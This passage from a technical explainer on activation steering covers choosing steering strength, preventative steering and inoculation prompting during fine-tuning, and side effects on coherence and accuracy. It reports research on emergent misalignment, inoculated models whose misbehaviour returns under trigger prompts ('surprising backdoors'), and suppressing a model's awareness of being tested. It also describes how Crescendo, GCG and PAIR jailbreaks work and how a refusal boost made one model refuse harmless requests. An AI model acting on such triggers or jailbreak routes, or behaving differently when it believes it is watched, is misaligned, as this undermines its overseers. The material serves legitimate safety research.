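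Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) identify a third cause in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using a simplified model that multiplies an activation by one matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Adding *α* times a steering vector changes each token's score by *α* times an amount fixed for that token. As *α* grows, these changes outweigh the original scores, and the few tokens whose scores rise most get nearly all the probability. This happens even without normalisation or unfamiliar activations.

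Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the boost gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it, so over some range of strengths the concept's words become more likely while several of them could still be chosen. The peak's position depends on the prompt, which implies that no single strength is best for every input. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that training has worked perfectly. They report the same patterns in eleven language models.

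Text breaks down at high strength. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, and a judge scored 313 responses for coherence. At a strength of 1, all 313 scored above 50 out of 100. That fell to 63 at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5. An engineer who tested only strengths 1 and 3 would not know where between them coherence began to fall.

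### Finding the ceiling

No known formula gives the right strength in advance, so engineers have to find it by testing. They first run the model on ordinary prompts and average the norm of the residual stream at the chosen layer to get *n*. Then they try a range of strengths and score the responses at each one separately for coherence and the target behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sweeps from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* starts with a fine sweep on a few prompts to find the useful range, then uses five evenly spaced settings on each side of zero for the full test.

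As the engineer tests higher strengths, the text eventually starts to degenerate, for instance by repeating itself or drifting off the subject. She notes the lowest strength at which this happens on any realistic set of prompts and stays clearly below it. Within that range, she chooses the smallest strength that fixes the fault, since more would increase dilution without any benefit. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the usable range was −5 to 5 in the study's own units.

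An experimenter should repeat the sweep of strengths whenever she changes the model, the layer, the tokens or the vector. Suppression needs its own sweep, because models often respond unequally to boosting and suppression. Testing only two strengths is also unsafe, because behaviour may not change smoothly between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which a moderate boost made an unwanted action more common and a stronger one made it rarer, while the text was still coherent.

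The same document gives one of the few published upper limits on strength for a large commercial model. The researchers suppressed an early version's representations of being tested to see how it would behave. They built vectors at all layers and scaled the whole set so that a strength of 1 matched the average activation norm in the middle layer. Degenerate or otherwise unusual output stayed negligible only up to a strength of roughly 0.1.

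At a single layer, a boost of 0.1 would leave the original content at 0.995 of its former size, which can hardly matter. The limit may have been so low because boosts accumulate across layers. In a hypothetical 50-layer model, boosting every layer by 0.1 in the same direction would add up to a strength of 5 if the norm stayed constant, and would shrink the original content to 0.20 of its former size. In a real model the norm changes with depth and the vectors differ between layers, so the true figure could be quite different. The researchers also set a strict standard, since they wanted almost no odd outputs. An engineer who boosts one layer should therefore treat 0.1 as a cautious starting point rather than a general limit.

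Even below the ceiling, the engineer needs a control to test whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Anthropic built control vectors from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", and suppressed those too. Suppressing the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects on misaligned behaviour. *VERS* uses random directions as controls, applied with the same strength and at the same tokens as the real vector.

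Sentence pairs probably make a stricter control than random directions. The model at least represents the difference between two sentences, whereas a random direction may correspond to nothing that the later layers use. Either control has to match the real vector in length, layer and tokens, because otherwise it disturbs the model by a different amount.

### Boosting compared with changing the weights

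A fixed boost at every token amounts to a small change in the weights. The second part of a layer ends by multiplying its input *x* by a matrix *W* and, in many models, adding a fixed vector *b* called the bias. Adding a steering vector afterwards gives

*Wx* + *b* + *mv* = *Wx* + (*b* + *mv*)

so, as Xu and colleagues point out, the boost is a new bias. An engineer could save it in the model's file and distribute a model with the boost built in.

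Fine-tuning usually changes the matrix too. If it adds Δ*W* to *W*, the output shifts by Δ*W* × *x*, which depends on the input, so it differs between tokens. A steering vector shifts every token equally. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) draws the same contrast for image generators. Fine-tuning's extra flexibility requires more numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has nearly 16.8 million. LoRA, a popular method that trains a compressed update, needs 65,536 at a typical setting, and a steering vector needs 4,096.

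*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out when editing activations can imitate fine-tuning. Adding Δ*h* to the input *h* of a weight matrix *W* changes the output by *W*Δ*h*, while adding Δ*W* to the matrix changes it by Δ*W* × *h*. The two changes have the same effect if an edit can make *W*Δ*h* equal Δ*W* × *h* for each input. In the type of layer that most current models use, an edit before the layer's second part cannot reproduce changes to that part's last matrix, but an edit after that part can.

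One recommendation is to edit the residual stream after the whole layer has finished. The MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the total magnitude at that point, and the rest came from attention and from what the stream already held. Adding a fixed vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the finished stream, because the layer adds that output to the stream anyway, but the choice matters for edits that depend on the activation.

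Adila and colleagues trained edits of that kind at every layer of four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On six tests, mostly of reasoning, they report average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Fixed vectors, one per layer and the same for every input, trailed full fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and the smallest edits that could vary with the input trailed it by 0.9 to 2.8 points. The gap between the two was widest for Gemma 3 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the fixed vectors trailed by 9.1 points and the variable edits by 0.2.

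Even those fixed vectors were trained for the task, so they are stronger than the vectors most engineers use. On a personality test with Gemma 2 9B, Xu and colleagues measured 50% accuracy without any change, 53% with a mean-difference vector, 97% with a vector trained on examples, and 100% with LoRA. The mean-difference vector's shortfall on this test came almost entirely from how the researchers had obtained it, rather than from the limits of adding a vector.

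However good the vector is, editing the stream still differs from fine-tuning a layer. Fine-tuning changes only what the layer adds to the stream, whereas an edit made after that addition changes the combined total and cannot adjust the earlier content and the addition separately. Adila and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of change together, which improved some results by up to 3.8% and did not improve others.

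The equivalence is also an approximation for small changes, and it may fail for large ones, including any boost near the ceiling. The practical advantage of a boost is that an engineer can change its strength between requests, restrict it to certain tokens or switch it off. But boosting isn't inherently less damaging than fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues scaled up LoRA and other weight changes in the same way as steering vectors, utility fell along similarly shaped curves.

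## Boosting during training to keep a trait from being learned

Fine-tuning data often teach a model more than the engineer wants. A chatbot trained on old customer conversations, for example, may learn about the products but also learn to agree with whatever the customer believes. The engineer could use a steering vector to suppress this sycophancy whenever the model generates text, but the vector and its side effects would remain for as long as anyone used the model. Preventative steering instead boosts sycophancy only during fine-tuning, so the finished model runs without any edit to its activations.

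Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, together with persona vectors. They tested it on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) then studied the evil trait in the Qwen model in detail, using the same training data and computing the vector in the same way.

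### The procedure

The engineer first needs a persona vector. Grant and colleagues had Qwen answer a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to be an evil assistant and once with a prompt telling it to be a helpful one. A judge model scored every answer for evil from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the "evil" answer scored at least 50 and the "helpful" one scored below 50. From the kept answers they computed a difference of means, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, but averaged over whole answers instead of a single answer letter.

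During fine-tuning, the program adds the vector to the residual stream at layer 20 of 28, at every token of the training text. Grant and colleagues usually set the strength to 2, which is a multiple of the raw vector rather than a fraction of the activation norm. The vector stays fixed while training adjusts a LoRA update to the weights. Three passes through 4,681 examples take about 15 minutes on one GPU.

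Finally, the engineer switches the boost off, which removes the vector from the model. By contrast, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that a boost saved in the weights persists under later fine-tuning, even where the behaviour reverts.

The training examples came in several degrees of nastiness. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives. The normal reply recommends active listening, the medium one suggests sleep deprivation, and the heavy one advises isolating the person from anyone who might disagree. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's answers to 20 test questions scored 0 for evil. Plain fine-tuning on the medium data raised the score to 34.3, and preventative steering held it to 1.3. On the heavy data, the score was 91.7 with plain fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. Raising the steering strength from 2 to 9 lowered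 the heavy-data score to 2.8.

A stronger boost also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the heavy replies in capital letters, so that the training data contained both a harmful habit and a harmless one, and measured how much of each the model learned.

| Strength | Evil score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
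| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At a strength of 3, the model learned little of the capitalisation, even though the researchers built the vector to capture evil, not letter case. An engineer who wants the model to learn the useful part of her data therefore can't simply increase the boost until the trait disappears. Standard tests would not reveal this side effect, because the model keeps its existing skills and only fails to learn a new one.

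### A model with one number

A simplified model shows why boosting a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose a single number measures how strongly the trait is present. The weights supply *w*, the boost supplies *s*, and the training data call for *t*. With a squared loss,

loss = (*w* + *s* − *t*)²

training adjusts *w* until the loss is zero, which happens at

*w* = *t* − *s*

When the engineer removes the boost, only *w* is left. The table assumes that *w* starts at 0.

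| Data call for (*t*) | Boost (*s*) | Loss at the start | Weights after training (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

With no boost, the weights learn the whole trait. With a boost of 2, they learn none of it, because the boost already supplies the full amount needed to fit the data. A boost of 3 supplies too much, so the weights learn to counteract it, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. The last row shows the same effect on neutral data, where any boost is too much.

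Real models have thousands of dimensions and a different loss, but researchers can still test the simplification's predictions. Training should push the weights towards the trait when the boost is weak and away from it when the boost is strong. As the boost increases past the point where the push reverses, the loss should rise while the trait keeps falling. The final value of *w* does not depend on its starting value, so the method should also remove a trait that the model already has. On neutral data, the trait should fall below its original level.

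### What the gradients show

The gradient is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Grant and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely this opposite direction lines up with the evil vector. Training pushes the activations towards evil when the value is positive and away from it when the value is negative.

On the heavy data, the average push along the evil direction was 0.0122 without a boost and −0.0214 with a boost of 2. The values are small, presumably because most of the training signal at a given token concerns the choice of the next word and has little to do with evil. A random vector of the same length did not reverse the push, and the model trained with it kept 98% of the evil score. The boost also reversed the push for four other traits, such as optimism and pirate speech, and for evil in three other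 models. For sycophancy, training already pushed slightly away from the trait without a boost, and the boost strengthened that push.

The researchers then varied the strength of the boost. The loss was lowest at 0.75, and the push changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. This match follows from the chain rule, since the slope of the loss with respect to the strength is the sum of the gradients along the vector, so it isn't independent evidence for the simplified model. The method works best well past this point, which is more informative. At a strength of 2, the loss on the training replies was higher than with no boost (3.97 against 3.70), yet the model learned much less of the trait.

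The results also matched the prediction about existing traits. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to an evil score of 91.7, then continued training it on the heavy data. With a boost of 2, the score ended 61 points lower than without one. At each boost strength they tried on both this model and a fresh one, the reductions in the final score differed by at most 2.8 points. The final score depended on the boost and hardly at all on the starting score, as *w* = *t* − *s* implies.

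The simplified model predicts the wrong amounts. If the loss is lowest at a boost of 0.75, fitting the data takes about 0.75 of the vector, so training with a boost of 1 should make the model slightly less evil than it was before training. But the model trained with a boost of 1 scored 63.3 for evil. After training with a boost of 2, the model's activations were further from evil along the vector than the original model's, yet it still scored 33.3. At least part of what it learned must therefore have used directions other than the persona vector.

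An experiment on the gradient supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained for one pass through the data with no boost, and changed only the part of the gradient that lay along the evil vector.

| Change to the gradient along the vector | Evil score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Always push away from evil | 0.5 |
| Always push towards evil | 96.1 |
| Remove it | 89.6 |

The direction of the push matters. Forcing it towards evil raised the score from 0 to 97.7 even on the normal data, which contain no evil advice, though it also made the text far less coherent. But removing the push made almost no difference here, whereas in the one-number case it would stop all learning. Removing this part of the gradient during preventative steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, so something else was still protecting the model.

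Hallucination is harder to prevent. Boosting its vector reversed the training push toward the trait, but even at a strength of 9 the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Tang and colleagues got similar results on three models. Fine-tuning alone raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100%. A boost of 3 reduced sycophancy to between 28% and 76%, but hallucination only to between 70% and 95%. The gradient measurement takes little compute and can identify an unpromising vector before training, but a good result does not guarantee that boosting the vector will keep the model from learning the trait.

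### Asking for the trait in the prompt

An engineer can supply the trait with words instead of a vector. In inoculation prompting, the engineer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. As with the vector, the idea is that if the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training needs to change the weights less. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the two methods side by side because of this similarity.

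Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the idea on models trained on replies with two traits. When the replies were playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the replies were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn the empathy. They also describe "overinoculation", in which the prompt draws out more of the trait than the replies contain, and training is expected to reduce the trait. This corresponds to *s* > *t* in the model with one number.

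Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen. Either method can look better at a higher setting, so where the data allowed, they chose settings at which both blocked about the same amount of harmless learning. The evil scores differ slightly from those above because these are separate runs.

| Trait | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
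|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Inoculation prompting worked about as well as preventative steering or better for the unwanted traits, and much better for evil on Llama (0.9 against 55.8). Preventative steering also had a side effect on optimism. The training data would have made the model more optimistic, but boosting optimism during training left it less optimistic than it was at the start. With inoculation prompting, it ended up roughly at its starting level.

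The two methods also affect training differently. On the heavy data, the inoculation prompts lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, as one would expect if they explain the bad behaviour, while the vector raised it at the strengths that protected best. The prompts brought the gradient's push along the evil direction close to zero but did not reverse it. When the researchers removed that part of the gradient completely, inoculation prompting worked just as well. Its effect therefore does not depend on the evil direction, even though both methods supply the same trait.

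This probably explains the clearest practical difference between preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which is their effect on traits a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 34.3 and trained it further on the medium data. Preventative steering lowered the score to 2.1, while a single fixed inoculation prompt lowered it to 25.5 on average and plain training lowered it to 30.3. In the simplified model, a boost larger than needed to fit the data causes training to reduce the trait, whereas a prompt that only makes the data less surprising leads to little change in the weights.

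The number of prompts strongly affected how evil the model became. On the heavy data, a fresh model's evil score was 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three prompts chosen at random across the examples, and 75.7 with ten. However, the single prompt also stopped the model from learning the capital letters.

Inoculated models can keep the trait and show it only in some contexts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly well beyond programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The inoculated models behaved well with ordinary system prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts about writing code also did so to some degree, even one that told the model to write *secure* code.

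Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that an inoculated model could misbehave when its system prompt negated the training instruction ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant") or merely copied its sentence structure. They call such triggers surprising backdoors. A system prompt meant to prevent the behaviour could therefore trigger it.

Preventative steering leaves no such phrase behind, but its results also depend on context. When Grant and colleagues tested their models with a system prompt other than the one used in training, the evil score after preventative steering fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the score after inoculation prompting fell from 31.6 to 1.2. Without either method, the score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the remaining trait was evidently tied to the training prompt, so an engineer who tests with a different prompt could wrongly conclude that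 the trait is nearly gone.

A vector has an advantage over a prompt when the prompt cannot bring out the trait. In one of Riché and colleagues' tests, the data contained hate speech, which the model refused to produce when asked, so the inoculation prompt did not help. In another, the data taught a cipher that the model did not yet know. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in three such tests, while preventative steering worked in two of them. Across all nine setups, these two methods best balanced blocking the bad trait and keeping the good one, compared with the other existing techniques.

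The researchers' own method replaces the vector with a LoRA update trained on the unwanted trait, which they attach during fine-tuning and then discard. On average it improved on both, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell by how much.

### New facts and harmless data

Fine-tuning a model on true facts can make it invent more false ones. Before fine-tuning, the model would not have produced either an invented fact or a true one from after its original training. Fine-tuning on the true fact can make the model more likely to state that particular fact, or more willing in general to state things it has no basis for.

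In September 2025, members of the team that introduced preventative steering tested whether it could separate the two. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, each rephrased into 20 short conversations. They compared boosting hallucination during training with suppressing it at generation time, each at the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

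| Method | Strength | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Suppression at generation time | 2 | 37% |

Suppression at generation time also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering hardly lowered them. Recall probably differed because suppression acts on every answer, including those in which the model correctly states something it learned only recently. Preventative steering acts before the model has learned the facts, so the weights can still store most of them. Even so, recall with preventative steering was 14 points lower than with plain fine-tuning.

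Hallucination returned to its original level in the September experiment but remained high in those by Grant and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. Two differences may explain this. The September experiment boosted every layer, while the others boosted only one. It also trained on true statements that encouraged the model to invent facts as a side effect, whereas the others trained directly on answers full of invented facts.

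The same team then tested two datasets that contained nothing to protect against. One held correct medical answers and the other held answers that Qwen had written itself. The second is closest to neutral, because the model would have given similar answers anyway. Training on either set without a boost did not make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Adding a boost lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their starting levels to about zero, as the simplified model predicts for *t* = 0. The evil score was already near zero and stayed there, so it could not fall much.

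The drops in sycophancy and invention may not be purely beneficial, because the training data gave no reason for either and the main check for side effects was MMLU. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, a similar overshoot lowered optimism, with no obvious benefit. An engineer who applies preventative steering as a precaution should therefore compare the finished model with both the original and a model fine-tuned without the boost.

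### The dispute over MMLU

Chen, Arditi and colleagues reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. One reader disputed this, estimating from the published chart for the evil trait that a boost of 1 lowered the evil score from about 90 to 50 and MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%.

The team replied by fine-tuning the model on the correct medical answers. With the evil vector at a strength of 3, the model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after plain fine-tuning and 72.4% before any training. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without the boost. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores for a given model and trait varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they raised the strength from 0 to 3.

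These results make a large general loss unlikely, but they do not answer the reader's objection, which was about using the evil vector on data that teach evil. The medical run used that vector on harmless data, and Tang and colleagues studied sycophancy and hallucination. In the case the reader raised, Grant and colleagues measured a coherence of 86 with preventative steering and 91 without it, but coherence is a poor measure of knowledge. A drop of eight points is still possible for some combinations of vector, data and strength.

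### Features in preference training

The training data discussed so far are examples to imitate. Developers usually follow this stage with training on preferences, in which each prompt has a chosen reply and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour replies like the chosen one. If the chosen replies happen to be more flattering or contain more emojis, the model can learn to flatter more or use more emojis too.

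Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to find differences between chosen and rejected replies before training starts. They group features that tend to be active together and check which groups are more active in the chosen replies. On Dolci, a public preference dataset, these differences predicted most of the later changes in the model's features (*R*² = 0.9). Among other things, the model learned from the chosen replies to comply with unsafe requests.

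To remove a lesson of this kind, they start from a standard result about training with a reward:

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* )

Here *π*₀ is the model's original probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x*, *π*\* is the probability after ideal training, *r* is the reward, and *β* sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of separate terms, one for each concept that the preferences favour. An engineer can then cancel the term for sycophancy and keep the term for accuracy. This resembles computing *t* − *s* separately for each concept.

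They try four ways of cancelling a term. Data filtering removes the examples or words that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting asks for it in the prompt. Activation steering boosts its feature during training. Reward shaping leaves the activations alone, reads off how strongly the feature is present as a score *s*ᵤ, and subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*ᵤ

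Activation steering and reward shaping can also make a model learn more of a wanted trait. Reward shaping does this by adding to the reward for the trait instead of subtracting from it. Steering does it by suppressing the wanted feature during training, so that the weights have to compensate. Filtering can only keep a trait from being learned, because removing examples adds no training signal.

In a first test, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training replies to add an unwanted trait, such as talking about goblins. All four methods reduced how much of the trait the model learned. Filtering individual words worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words.

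Real preference data were harder to work with because the concepts overlap. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model's use of tables, emojis and dashes usually changed as well. Methods based on SAE features had narrower side effects but removed less of the formatting overall. The autoencoder had probably split "bold text" into several features, so picking one missed the rest.

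The researchers first tried to restore refusals of harmful requests by steering the model's activations on the chosen replies. Afterwards, the refusal vector had less effect on the model, and they suspect that training had adjusted the weights to counteract it. Boosting the unwanted behaviour on the rejected replies worked better. Reward shaping gave the most consistent results across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, perhaps because it changes what training rewards without forcing the model to respond at a particular layer.

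Raising *λ* to make a model more playful kept increasing playfulness, but accuracy on OLMES, a collection of general tests, fell roughly in proportion. Raising *λ* to reduce sycophancy only brought it back to about its level before preference training, and very high values lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Reward shaping had a limited effect on sycophancy because the preference data held few clear examples of it outside physics questions.

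*Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a model to correct or withdraw its own invented facts, using readings of the model's internal features as part of the reward. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but part of that reduction comes from generating 32 candidates and keeping the best.

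## Effects on the text and on task performance

Boosting a feature while a model generates text can make the writing worse and the answers less accurate. Lower accuracy is harder to notice than bad writing, because a boosted model can give wrong answers in clear, confident prose.

### How the text changes

At low strengths, the concept starts to appear in answers where it doesn't belong, as the bridge did in Golden Gate Claude's recipe. At higher strengths, the answer drifts away from the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while they boosted a feature for body positions, and the model began by describing standing, sitting and lying down. The researchers had set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on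 average, based mainly on relevance. Without a boost, the averages were around 90.

With a still stronger boost, the model repeats itself. McKenzie and colleagues saw this even though their software penalised repetition. The repeated words often describe the goal, so a model boosted for creativity may fill a story with "ideas" and "creative". If the boost is increased further, the text eventually becomes incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, coherence collapsed at strengths of 3 and 5, and some of the worst responses were nearly empty or consisted of repeated markers.

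Each of these problems appears at different strengths for different features. When McKenzie and colleagues applied one strength to all features, some produced gibberish and others had too little effect. The direction of steering also matters. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), coherence in Qwen2.5-7B fell earlier and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they steered the model towards neutral replies. This may be because the model's normal replies are already close to neutral.

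The settings that control the output best often damage it too. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested eight strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5 of the activation norm, at each of 28 layers. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as the strength rose. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared boosting with instructions in the prompt. Boosted answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. These averages cover all the trials, so they probably overstate the damage from a well-chosen strength.

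### How researchers score coherence

Most studies have a second language model score each answer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints the instructions that Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave the judge in their work on persona vectors. The judge gives 0 to text that makes no sense, 50 to text that makes some sense but rambles, and 100 to text that shows the model clearly understood the question. It must ignore whether the answer is correct, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100. Confusingly, the same instructions reserve 100 for answers without hallucinations.

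The judge in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* scores fluency from 0 to 2 and must ignore whether the text follows the original instruction. A well-written passage about body positions could therefore score 2 even if the question was about probability.

Researchers can guard against this by scoring several things and combining the scores. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) boosts the use of analogies and has a judge rate each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy (*a*), its fluency (*f*) and how well it does the task (*t*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

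score = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*f* + 1/*t*)

An answer that scores 5 for analogy, 1 for fluency and 5 for the task has an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. Using the harmonic mean stops a model from scoring well by stuffing its answers with analogy words.

Perplexity measures fluency without a judge. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p* )

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Garbled text has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. Repetitive text can have a low perplexity, however, so this measure may miss one of the commonest signs of an excessive boost.

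Results also depend on how researchers use the scores. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests each setting on five questions and looks for the one that expresses a trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. This favours settings close to that minimum, and an average of 75 can include an answer that makes no sense. *Look Before You Steer* discards collapsed answers before calculating how often a boosted model refuses, so an engineer also needs to know how many answers collapsed.

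A judge's scores are easier to interpret alongside scores for good human writing. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* reports an average judge score of 4.91 for 259 passages from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, and 3.5 for text generated with the eight boost settings chosen for further use.

### Accuracy on standard tests

Coherence scores don't show whether a model can still perform tasks well, and few studies check both coherence and task performance. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) lists twelve earlier works on steering. Five checked coherence, three checked performance on standard tests, and none checked both.

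Some boosts leave accuracy almost unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a vector once lowered MMLU accuracy by only a couple of points, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make four models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, less likely to refuse harmless requests. They measured perplexity and tested each model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

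Only one of the 20 combinations did statistically significant damage. A vector trained directly on example answers cut the MMLU accuracy of Qwen-7B from 62% to 33% and raised its perplexity from about 4 to 16. But each test had only 500 questions, and drops of up to 8 points in other combinations were not statistically significant, so moderate losses are still possible.

Boosting SAE features can do far more harm. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a short request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The table shows Auto Steer's effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

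| Goal of the boost | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Persuasive | 61.4% |
| Concise | 60.8% |
| Emotional | 33.3% |
| Humorous | 32.2% |
| Educational | 24.7% |

A model boosted to be educational did no better on MMLU's four-option questions than the 25% expected from guessing. The model's text also scored below 2 out of 5 for coherence with the three goals that had the lowest accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 62.0% accuracy with the educational goal, but only 36.3% with the motivational goal.

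Which abilities a model loses can also depend on what the boost suppresses. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their logic, whether or not the conclusion is believable. At the best strengths, 0.4 to 0.6, perplexity hardly changed. But the steering works by suppressing the content of the text, and as it did so, accuracy on factual questions dropped sharply, while formal logic often held up better. Perplexity alone would not show which abilities a model had lost.

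### Boosting a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most detailed accounts of this kind of loss. It describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6 of 32, because the training error was much lower there than at the other layers they tried. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusals of harmful requests the most, so they used it for the main tests. They clamped it to 10 as a compromise and to 12 for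 maximum safety.

| Measure | No boost | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a test set that includes requests disguised as fiction or research. In a Crescendo attack, another model opens with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

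The boost made the model much safer against these attacks, but at strength 12 the model refused most harmless requests and solved fewer than half as many maths problems. By comparison, a system prompt about safety reduced the success of Crescendo attacks to 29.4% and changed MMLU and GSM8K accuracy by at most one point. It was less effective on WildGuard, where the model refused 69.5% of harmful requests.

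O'Brien and colleagues found that boosting a refusal feature lowered scores on three accuracy tests because the model gave more wrong answers. None of the answers were refusals, though one would expect such a feature to cause them. On MMLU, the boosted model chose option C far more often than before. Accuracy fell in every category, including maths.

A much weaker boost was enough against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks, which add a string of characters to a prompt, chosen with the help of a model's gradients, to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Clamping feature 22373 and a second refusal feature to 4 reduced the attacks' success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by three points, and GSM8K accuracy rose by two. The researchers suggest that the added characters work by suppressing refusal features, which clamping prevents.

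PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. Clamping feature 22373 to the same strength, 4, reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. A clamp of 12 reduced it to 10.0%, but accuracy collapsed at that strength.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

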